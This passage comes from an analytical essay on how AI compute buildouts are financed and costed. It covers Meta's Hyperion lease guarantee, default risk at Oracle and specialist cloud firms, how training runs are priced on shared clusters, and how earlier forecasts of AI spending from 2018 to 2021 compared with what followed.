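In some cases, a company helps set up the entity that leases it a data centre. In October 2025, Meta announced such an arrangement for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80 per cent of a joint venture, and Meta owns 20 per cent. The venture will pay about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, excluding servers. Meta contributed land and half-finished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about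 $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

A company called Beignet borrowed most of the rest. The bond manager PIMCO and other investors bought the debt, and Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock took more than $3 billion of it. *Study*, by the blogger findvalue23, reports that Beignet owns Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus and rent it to Meta.

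Meta's leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Lenders would normally refuse to finance a $27 billion building on a four-year lease, because they could be left with an empty data centre in rural Louisiana. Meta therefore guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time, Meta pays the difference. Findvalue23 adds that Meta must pay its rent even if construction is late, with credits to be refunded later, and must cover any costs above 105 per cent of the budget.

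Meta's accounts for March 2026 treat the parts of this arrangement very differently:

| Item | Amount | Treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 20 per cent stake | $2.4 billion | an asset on the balance sheet |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.3 billion | in the notes until the leases begin |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | up to about $28 billion | in the notes, with no debt recorded |
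| Meta's remaining contributions | about $3 billion | in the notes |
| Most that Meta could lose | $46 billion | in the notes |

Meta records no debt for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. It also leaves the venture's borrowing off its balance sheet because, it says, it doesn't control the venture. In its view, the decisions that most affect the venture's finances are finding new tenants and selling the buildings, and Meta doesn't have the power to make them. The venture has no new tenants to find until Meta leaves, and IFR, a news service on capital markets, argues that investors should treat Meta's judgement as borderline.

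The $46 billion is a worst case, and more than a quarter of it is rent for buildings that Meta expects to use. But the guarantee is riskier than it appears in Meta's accounts. If Meta left, the most likely reason would be that it needed fewer data centres. Other companies would probably need fewer too, so the campus would lose value just when Meta had to make up the shortfall.

Deals like this also make capital spending a less complete measure of what the companies build. Meta's partners are due to provide 80 per cent of the $27 billion for Hyperion, and that money will not count as Meta's capital spending. In March 2026, Meta set aside another $1.5 billion of data centre assets to contribute to a similar project.

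### Borrowers with weaker finances

Meta, Amazon and Alphabet could cut back their data centres and still have profitable businesses in advertising or retail. Oracle, which rents out data centres on a large scale, has less other business to rely on. According to ICICI Bank, it is the only one of the five hyperscalers without a high credit rating.

Judging by the price of insurance against default, lenders consider Oracle a riskier borrower than Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. In October 2026, the price for Oracle's debt reached a record 325 basis points, according to Reuters, or about $325,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. Prices for the other three companies also set records but stayed well below Oracle's.

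The price can be turned into a rough probability:

yearly chance of default ≈ insurance price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

Investors usually assume that lenders lose 60 per cent of their money when a company defaults. On that assumption, Oracle's chance of defaulting is about 5.4 per cent a year (3.25 ÷ 60), or nearly one in four over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of default insurance charge extra for bearing the risk.

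Specialist cloud companies, which do little except rent out AI chips, have paid more than 9 per cent to borrow. The dispute over service lives matters greatly to them because they could fail if their chips stop earning money before the loans are repaid. A company that borrows $10 billion at 9 per cent to buy chips, and repays the principal in equal parts over six years, owes $1.67 billion of principal and $0.9 billion of interest in the first year. If nobody wants to rent the chips after three years, it still owes $5 billion and has no income from them. If Meta's chips became obsolete that early, it would report lower profits and buy new ones.

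Money was therefore much scarcer for some builders than for others. An analyst who treated Oracle as typical would have expected the boom to reach a financial limit sooner than an analyst who treated Alphabet as typical.

### Warnings about leverage

Central bankers worry more about who has lent to AI companies as a group than about any one company. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related businesses, up from almost nothing. They expected the total to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030 and warned that off-balance-sheet arrangements may hide how much a company owes.

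In March 2026, BIS called such arrangements "shadow borrowing". It said that banks often provide credit to the companies that own the data centres, and that insurers hold some of the debt. If AI revenue disappointed investors, the owners might be unable to replace loans as they fell due, and the technology companies might have to pay on several guarantees at once. According to The Straits Times, the Bank of England gave a similar warning in September 2026, saying that markets could still fall more steeply, especially if investors began to doubt how fast AI was developing or how quickly businesses were adopting it.

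Funds charged AI companies almost the same interest as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the base rate compared with 6.1, while share prices implied enormous future profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. But both prices could be right. A lender gets the same interest however well the company does, so it cares only about the chance of default. A company could have an average chance of failing and a much better than average chance of becoming extremely valuable.

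One of the two main replies to the warnings is that the risk is still limited. Aldasoro and colleagues themselves called it moderate, partly because the largest AI companies had historically carried much less debt than other firms. AI investment in data centres and chip factories was then about 1 per cent of US GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. That comparison soon became outdated, as Goldman Sachs later estimated 1.8 per cent for 2026.

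The other reply is that lenders still want more of the companies' bonds. Victoria Fernandez, chief market strategist at Crossmark Global Investments, told Reuters that orders for the new bonds had exceeded the amount on sale. This is good evidence that the companies can raise money now, but it doesn't show that they can repay it. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to pay for 35 per cent of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027, about the same share as in 2026. It sees the companies' rising purchase commitments and slow growth in AI revenue as the main threats to further borrowing.

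### What a forecaster could have calculated

In 2021, Meta had operating cash flow of $57.7 billion and capital spending of $18.7 billion. It published these figures in February 2022, a few weeks after Lohn and Musser's report and months before the XPT began. At that point, Meta had not yet sold any bonds.

A cautious forecaster could have assumed that Meta's cash flow would never grow beyond $57.7 billion a year, and that lenders would offer it one year's cash flow. Meta could then have spent $115 billion in a single year, half of it borrowed. At 6 per cent, roughly the average rate for highly rated American companies in October 2026, the interest would be $3.5 billion a year, which Meta could easily have paid from its cash flow. The next table extends the calculation over five years.

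| Assumed borrowing | Most that Meta could spend, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | $288 billion |
| One year's cash flow | $346 billion |
| Two years' cash flow | $404 billion |

Meta's capital spending from 2022 to 2025, plus the midpoint of its planned range for 2026, comes to about $305 billion. Borrowing the equivalent of one year's cash flow, on top of the cash flow itself, would have covered this with about $40 billion to spare, before interest. The estimate of borrowing was also close to the $58.7 billion of bonds Meta had outstanding at the end of 2025, though this was partly luck, because Meta could have borrowed much more by then.

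Cotra based her estimate of borrowing on market value, which gives far larger sums than cash flow but changes quickly. Cash flow was the steadier guide to what Meta could afford. In 2022, when technology shares fell, the company's operating cash flow dropped by only 12 per cent and its capital spending rose by two thirds.

The calculation assumes Meta spent nothing on buybacks, dividends or acquisitions, which its shareholders would not have accepted in 2022 without a very good reason. It estimates what Meta could have spent, not what it would have wanted to spend. It also excludes Hyperion and the other leases, so the amount available for building was even larger.

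It would have changed a forecast of total investment much more than a forecast of the most expensive training run. If Meta had put the whole $115 billion into six-year servers, their depreciation would have been about $19 billion a year. An experiment that used all of them for a year would have cost about that much, close to Carey's limit of $20 billion, and a three-month run would have cost about $5 billion. A research budget gave Carey a reasonable upper limit for one experiment, but it didn't show how many machines a company could buy, or account for the five years of use those machines would have left after a year's training.

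## How computers bought for customers also serve training

A company can train a model on its computers for a few months and cover their cost by using them for other work the rest of the time. OpenAI's 2018 post gave this as a reason to expect larger training runs. Most of companies' neural network computing at the time went to inference, which means running models that are already trained, so they could repurpose, or afford to buy, much larger fleets of chips for training. OpenAI thought this could keep the trend going for several more years, as long as there was enough money to be made.

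The post argued first that a company can move chips from serving users to training, which works only if the chips suit training and the users can spare them. Its second argument, which has held up better, was that a company can buy more chips than a research project would justify because it expects customers to pay for most of the chips' working life.

### What a run on a shared cluster costs

Suppose a company pays $3 billion for a cluster that lasts four years, and trains one model on it for 90 days. The run's share of the price is:

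cost of the run = price of the cluster × days of training ÷ days of useful work in the cluster's life

If the $3 billion cluster works every day for four years, the 90-day training run uses about 6 per cent of its 1,460 days, which comes to $185 million of the price. Whoever uses the machines on the other 1,370 days pays for the remaining $2.8 billion. If the owner finds work for the cluster only half the time, the run's share doubles to $370 million. If there is no other work, the run's share is the full $3 billion.

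We can price the same run at cloud rates if we assume the cluster has 75,000 chips, at $40,000 each including servers and network. Ninety days of training then takes 162 million chip-hours. In 2024 a developer could rent an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, for about $2 an hour, so the run would cost about $324 million. The owner needs $1.14 an hour per chip to recover the purchase price over four years, which leaves 86 cents for electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

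| How the 90-day run is priced | Cost | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost, cluster always busy | $185 million | 6% |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $324 million | 11% |
| Owner's cost, cluster busy half the time | $370 million | 12% |
| Cluster bought for this run alone | $3 billion | 100% |

Estimates for real models differ just as widely. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* put the cost of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million and the amortised cost of the training run, including electricity, at $40 million. Estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice the amortised cost.

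The simple formula assigns the same cost to every day, although chips lose value fastest when they are new. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* instead assumes that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its remaining value each year. By that method, the 90-day run costs about $240 million on a new cluster and $170 million on a year-old one. Developers usually want the newest chips for their largest runs, so the simple formula's estimate of $185 million is probably a little low.

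Renting chips can greatly reduce the money a developer needs to train a model, as in the case of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a rental cost of about $390 million, or a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 revenue. Buying that many chips at $40,000 each would have cost about $2.5 billion, or two thirds of its revenue. The rental cost could range from $130 million, using the lowest value of every range, to $1.2 billion, using the highest.

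### Which price the forecasters used

| Forecast | How it priced a training run |
|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Google's own cost, assumed to be a tenth of its rental price |
| Cotra, 2020 | rental price, lowered in 2022 to what large companies pay |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | cloud rental price, with chips running at full speed |
| Cottier, 2023 | purchase price spread over two years |
| Crox, 2025 | cost of building the whole data centre |

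None of the forecasts from 2018 to 2022 in this table counted the price of a whole cluster as the cost of one run, so they didn't overstate the cost of training in that way. But estimates based on an owner's cost or a rental price assume that somebody else pays for the rest of the machine's life. Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for one experiment would pay for a 90-day run on a cluster worth about $324 billion, which no company could have bought from its research budget. So a run at his ceiling was possible only if an industry with other uses for the machines had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

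Even if Carey was exactly right about the run, a reader who took the $20 billion as a limit on what companies would spend on AI hardware would have been off by a factor of 16. Companies can already spend about that much on a single site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and over 600 megawatts of computing equipment by late 2025. At Epoch AI's general price of $38 billion per gigawatt, a campus that size would cost about $23 billion, though Amazon probably paid less because it designs the chips itself.

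Crox instead compared the full price of a $10 billion data centre with Google's yearly research budget. If everything in the data centre lasted four years, a 90-day training run there would cost about $620 million, or little more than 1 per cent of that budget.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI's 2018 argument started from the fact that inference used more computing than training. Research has since used at least as much computing as inference at the leading developers.

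| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share spent on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | at most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
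| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research, so its total is higher than the roughly $6 billion the documents imply. The figures probably leave out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products.

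Denain and Wu found that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models. That was 7 per cent of all OpenAI's compute spending. They point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because researchers lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending.

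Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Dividing its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion the same way gives the $8 billion figures in the table. Spending on inference more than quadrupled in a year while spending on research grew by more than half, so OpenAI's users took a larger share of its machines without leaving researchers with fewer.

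Epoch AI took the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports and those for MiniMax and Z.ai from stock market filings. The best figures for a leading developer come from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that free users used up to $640 million of compute in the first half of 2026, on top of the $2.4 billion for paying customers. The remaining two thirds of the compute went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

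Paying customers used about a quarter of Anthropic's compute but brought in $16.3 billion of revenue, almost seven dollars for each dollar of compute that served them. This revenue is enough to cover the cost of the rest of the fleet, so Anthropic isn't mainly training on machines that its customers leave idle. OpenAI's 2018 post was right that customers would make larger fleets affordable, but they do so more through the prices they pay than by providing spare machines.

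### How much of the world's compute the developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate depends on two uncertain numbers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured by peak speed, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It divided the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed by the power its chips draw, assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and the price of a GPU-hour gives 1.64 million.

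The estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, with an interval from 0.84 million to 1.72 million. It is less reliable because its power figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity as OpenAI, but it spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

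Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but data centres take time to install them. The next table combines Epoch AI's May estimates of the world total with its September estimates for five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

| Delay between sale and use | Compute in operation | Share of OpenAI and Anthropic | Share of all five developers |
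|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 16 million | 18% | 38% |
| Six months | 12 million | 24% | 51% |

Meta and Google use a lot of the remaining compute to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Smaller developers and companies that run freely available models also need chips.

A single training run uses a very small share of all AI compute. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 63,000 H100s, or about 1 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2024. Lohn and Musser projected that, if the old trend continued, a single run would need the entire supply a year later.

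### Why chips can't move freely between uses

A large training run needs fast links between its chips. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection delays all of them. But a finished model can answer a user's question on a small group of chips that isn't connected to the others. A company can therefore serve its customers from chips at many sites, even if it couldn't easily combine those chips for one training run.

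In 2018, OpenAI noted that the compute used for one model differs greatly from a company's total, because researchers could split the work among only so many chips. Between 2014 and 2016, they gained little from adding more chips. Faster links between chips and new methods, such as processing many more examples at once, then raised the limit.

Fast links are also expensive. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, the network that joins the servers accounts for 17 per cent of the average cost of hardware and energy. At that share, an owner who left it out of the $3 billion cluster would save about $500 million but could not offer the cluster for large training runs. An owner who expects only inference customers may prefer to save the money.

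Fast links matter most for the final training run. Many experiments are small enough to fit on part of a cluster. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those answers is inference, so machines suited to serving customers can do much of the work.

Demand from users also varies through the day. Suppose a service needs 100,000 chips at its busiest hour and an average of 60,000. That leaves 40 per cent of its chips idle on average, but a 90-day training run can't use them because it needs the same chips day and night. Short experiments and jobs that generate training data can run in the quiet hours.

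Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, but it has had little to spare because customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, it rents extra machines at short notice and pays more for them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that these rentals turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss in the third, when they made up about half of its compute bill.

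Some of the obstacles are contractual. When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the cloud company may control the machines that run the model, in which case the developer can't move them to research. Epoch AI estimates that such machines made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Suppliers also have their own AI products, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend less on any one supplier, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to one of four families of chips.

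Companies also build some clusters for training first and find customers for them later. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole site, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. As with a cluster built for customers, training costs little relative to the purchase price as long as somebody pays to use the cluster for the rest of its life.

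### Is this hidden funding?

When a company trains models on its own fleet, its cloud customers in effect fund the training indirectly, because their payments help to buy the machines. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and gave about half of its machine learning compute to its cloud business. It doesn't publish how much DeepMind gets, which is the main reason Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for DeepMind is so wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Outsiders can't tell from Google's accounts what its models cost to train.

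The description fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because they rent nearly all their machines and the rent appears in their accounts. In the example, a developer that rents the cluster for 90 days pays $324 million, well above the $185 million the hardware costs the owner for that time. Other customers don't subsidise the run unless the developer pays less than the owner's full cost, as it might under the discounts cloud partners have offered.

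The cluster's owner raises the $3 billion for the developer and takes the risk that nobody will want the cluster after the training run. This explains how OpenAI could train GPT-4.5 without owning much hardware. But the developer avoids that risk only if it can rent for a short time, and owners of the largest clusters increasingly ask for long contracts.

If the developer has to rent the $3 billion cluster for its full four years at $2 per chip-hour, it owes $5.3 billion in total. The 90-day run uses $324 million of that, and the developer must pay the other $4.9 billion whether or not it can use the machines. It is in almost the same position as a company that bought the cluster with borrowed money.

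Anthropic now gets much of its compute on such terms. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum sums regardless of use, and it can't leave its five-year leases with Broadcom unless there is a default. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, 1.5 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The SpaceX contract, which covers xAI's data centres, is more flexible because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

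Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that payments on Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion run until 2045. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centres that partners set up for it, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic now carries much of the risk that cloud companies once carried for it, and it depends on its own customers to keep the machines in use.

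### When the developers use most of the fleet

Up to 2025, OpenAI and probably Anthropic added compute faster than the world as a whole. In a scenario from Epoch AI, two developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If all five leading developers grew that fast, starting from their combined 38 per cent share in the table, they would need every AI chip in the world by the spring of 2029.

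They would have to slow down before then, because other users have long contracts and needs of their own. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had already risen by about 30 per cent that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. A developer can outbid other users for existing machines, but the price rises as machines become scarcer.

Once the developers' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects hyperscalers' capital spending to grow by about 70 per cent a year and the cost-effectiveness of chips by about 30 per cent a year, which together suggest that total compute would grow two- to threefold a year. The developers' compute would then double every 8 to 12 months, whereas OpenAI's has recently doubled every six months. Growth would slow markedly but would not stall unless capital spending also stopped growing.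 Even then, Epoch AI points out, the stock of chips would keep rising for years.

Training runs could grow faster than the total stock of computers for a while. Final training runs took only 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A developer that raised this share to a third could make its final runs 4.5 times as large on the same machines, which equals about eleven months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate since 2020. It would have to take computing power away from experiments or customers.

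OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although its computing fleet was growing quickly. Epoch AI concluded that the fleet had become large relative to training runs, which left room for much bigger ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, projected that the leading company in 2027 would use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, more than for training runs or for serving outside customers.

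The financial risk also grows with the developers' share of the world's chips. An owner who loses a developer renting a small part of the total can probably find another customer at a similar price. But if a few developers rent most of the chips and one of them fails, owners have to find new users for a large part of the world's chips at once. Suppose the rent for the $3 billion cluster falls from $2 to $1 per chip-hour after the 90-day run. Even if the owner keeps every chip busy for the remaining 1,370 days, it earns less than $2.5 billion, which doesn't cover the $2.8 billion still to recover on the hardware, and it also has to pay for electricity.

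## What could be seen before 2022

By the end of 2021, OpenAI had said it would need billions of dollars for computing. Its researchers had published a formula for how much models would improve as they grew larger, and customers had begun to pay for GPT-3. Over most of the same period, the largest known training runs hardly grew. A forecaster could therefore find good evidence for either a surge in spending or a stall.

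### 2018 and 2019: OpenAI's promises

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified to Congress on 26 June 2018, at a hearing recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he expected the compute trend to continue but gave no end date, and he said existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years". He went further at the hearing, where, as Carey quoted him, he expected the trend itself "to continue for the next 5 years".

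The written claim about yearly increases was right, but the spoken one was far too high. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would multiply compute by about 145,000. Two years after that deadline, Grok 4 used only about 3,100 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Brockman's reasons were mostly about hardware. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that were designing AI computers, and researchers were learning to use more chips at once. He also said that investment in AI research was rising quickly because companies could soon turn advances into valuable products, such as self-driving cars. A careful reader could have concluded that hardware would not stop the growth, but would have learned little about who would pay for it.

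Brockman later testified in court that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Quartz (2026). That is an increase of more than 1,600-fold over nine years, or about 2.3-fold a year, which is much slower than the trend he described to Congress.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars because it had decided to grow much faster than its founders had planned. In October, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the charity United Way, which said it raised $4.6 billion a year.

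A company seeking investors has good reason to name a large sum, so a sceptic could have ignored the March statement. Altman's statement was harder to ignore, because OpenAI had announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But that money could have paid for years of research and many medium-sized models, so it didn't show that anyone would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run.

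### 2020: the scaling laws and GPT-3

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's accuracy to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. They measured accuracy by loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, used this version for GPT-3:

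loss = 2.57 × (training compute in petaflop/s-days)^−0.048

By this formula, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 10 per cent. The table applies the formula to GPT-3 and to larger models. Its costs are based on the usual estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and a constant price of computation.

| Training compute | Loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | $4.6 million |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | $46 million |
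| 100 times GPT-3 | 1.39 | $460 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 1.24 | $4.6 billion |

This was important new evidence for investors because a developer could estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. GPT-3's loss was close to the value extrapolated from smaller models. Gwern had suspected that the gains would already be shrinking at GPT-3's size, and he changed his mind when they weren't.

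The same table also supports a pessimistic reading, because each further 10 per cent costs ten times as much as the one before. CSET later listed diminishing returns among the pressures against larger models. Against the pessimistic reading, Gwern argued that the last improvements might be the most valuable, because a model learns spelling and grammar early and its remaining errors are mostly in harder things such as reasoning. But the formula predicts only loss, and customers don't pay for a lower loss in itself. Gwern admitted that he didn't know what a model with a lower loss would be able to do, and as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

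### Two early forecasts of larger budgets

Gwern concluded from these results that developers could train models with trillions of parameters for $10 million to $100 million, and he expected someone to try 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's scale. He mocked the idea that this was too expensive. To show how little anyone had spent so far, he priced AI in thousandths of a Manhattan Project, which Carey had used to estimate the most a government would spend. Gwern estimated that a model 100 times GPT-3's size would cost at most a hundredth of that programme.

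He also described how OpenAI might pay for growth. Better models would bring new abilities, "enabling further funding for still more compute & scaling, in a virtuous cycle". The investment that followed came in stages, much like this. The estimated $40 million cost of GPT-4's training run also falls within his range.

He was wrong about the competition. He wrote that Google and DeepMind had the chips and the money but didn't believe that scale was enough, so he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an "arms race". In 2025 he added a note to his essay conceding that it had roughly done so.

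Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang*, made the opposite mistake by predicting that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". He argued that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, so any of them could afford a $1 billion model. By counting capital spending, he avoided one of the main weaknesses in Carey's ceiling.

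No such project had appeared nine months later. Jones called his own post "shrill" and wrote that persuading people with large budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". Models far more than 100 times GPT-3's scale did arrive, but it took years. What a company can afford is a poor guide to when its executives will decide to spend the money. A commenter had made this point under the post with the example of carmakers, which had long been able to see that electric cars were coming but were still slow to build them.

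Jones also estimated that the chips for GPT-3, then the largest language model, cost $5 million, or about 1 per cent of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the financial year that ended in January 2021. Part of the increase came from buying Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. If the largest language model accounted for so little of a quarter's sales, demand for such models can't have explained much of the rest, even though the increase looks in retrospect like the start of the boom. The sales did show that cloud companies were already used to buying AI chips in bulk.

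### First customers and new investors

In 2020, OpenAI opened an interface to GPT-3 that let software developers send the model text and pay for its replies. A commenter on Jones's post suggested several possible reasons for the release, including that it had simply seemed like a cool thing to do. Another was that the interface might be a demonstration for investors that would help OpenAI raise "the $10bn punt they need to keep abreast of Google". Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI about two and a half years later.

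In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub built it into Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot was the clearest sign that professionals might use a language model every day. But GitHub was still giving it away as a preview, so no one could tell from its popularity what users would pay. OpenAI's total revenue in 2022 was only $28 million, after two years of selling access to GPT-3.

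Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $124 million in 2021 without a product, enough for about 27 training runs the size of GPT-3. This suggested that investors other than Microsoft would now fund the approach. But it may also have resulted from venture capital being unusually easy to raise that year, and some backers were known for their interest in AI safety, so they may have wanted more than a financial return.

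### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. It contained much more about money than most forecasts of the time.

| Year | What Kokotajlo predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | the most expensive run cost about $178 million |
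| 2023 | revenue repays training costs "within a year or so" | OpenAI's revenue reached $133 million a month |
| 2024 | nothing "substantially bigger"; the largest run uses about 5×10²⁵ FLOP | developers trained bigger models, and in 2025 Grok 4 used ten times that compute |
| 2024 | excitement fades and the chip shortage eases | the shortage continued, and capital spending by the four largest builders rose by about 60 per cent |
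| 2026 | excitement returns, shares soar and capital pours into chip factories | the four builders plan to spend about $730 billion |

The forecast about revenue was right in a narrow sense, since OpenAI's revenue of $133 million a month could have paid for a $178 million training run in about six weeks. The company still lost money because it also had to pay for experiments, staff and the computers that served its users.

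Kokotajlo's main error about investment was predicting a pause in 2024, when he expected companies to stop training bigger models and spend their money on improving the ones they had. Like Cotra and the XPT's superforecasters, he expected growth to slow soon after the first large increase. He also thought companies would be willing to spend a little less than Cotra forecast. He was probably right about that for 2025, since the leading runs seem to have cost less than her figure of $1 billion, but compute still grew much faster than he expected.

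In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo how he had made his predictions. Kokotajlo said he had extended the trends in Cotra's work and asked at each step what people could obviously do next with the technology. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years, and agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

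Others have judged the forecast more generously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right," then lists exceptions about export controls, the board game Diplomacy and propaganda. For forecasting investment, the predicted pause in 2024 matters much more than those exceptions, because an investor who believed in it would have sold just as the largest increases began.

### The plateau of 2018 to 2021

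The strongest evidence for a stall was Lyzhov's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once from 2018 to 2021, after growing roughly a thousandfold (about ten doublings) in the previous three years. By then, more than half of the five years in Brockman's spoken prediction had passed and growth had almost stopped, so anyone who believed the prediction should have changed their mind.

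The finding depended on difficult estimates. Lyzhov calculated that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had used about 2×10²³ FLOP. Someone else had earlier calculated 2.4×10²⁴, which would have put AlphaStar far above GPT-3 and roughly on OpenAI's trend line. The gap came mainly from different assumptions about how many versions of the program DeepMind had trained at once. Lyzhov used DeepMind's later, more detailed paper. Another reader then found an error in his calculation, and correcting it reduced his figure to 6×10²². The highest estimate was 40 times the lowest, but the better estimates supported the plateau.

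Lyzhov's readers suggested two causes. Gwern blamed disruptions to supply and demand, in which case growth might resume once they passed. Another commenter asked who had earned the money to pay for even the first $5 million to $12 million model. For AI to take off, this reader wrote, "it has to pay for itself", which would require highly profitable applications, and the reader thought these were very likely to come. The comment correctly described the lack of such applications in 2021 and gave no reason to expect it to last.

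GPT-3 fell below the trend line, which Lohn and Musser took as a possible sign that the slowdown had begun. CSET's later summary added evidence about demand, finding that developers overwhelmingly downloaded small models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. But OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and didn't offer it for download, so download counts would miss the customers paying for the largest models.

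In 2020, Gwern proposed a test, which was whether organisations beyond the few already interested in very large models would begin to train them. On 26 October, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, no one had come near GPT-3, and this result supported the sceptics. But the test was slow to detect change. DeepMind apparently started work on Gopher, its own large language model, fairly soon after GPT-3 but didn't publish the results until December 2021, so for more than a year forecasters who relied on published models could not see that one of the richest laboratories had changed its mind.

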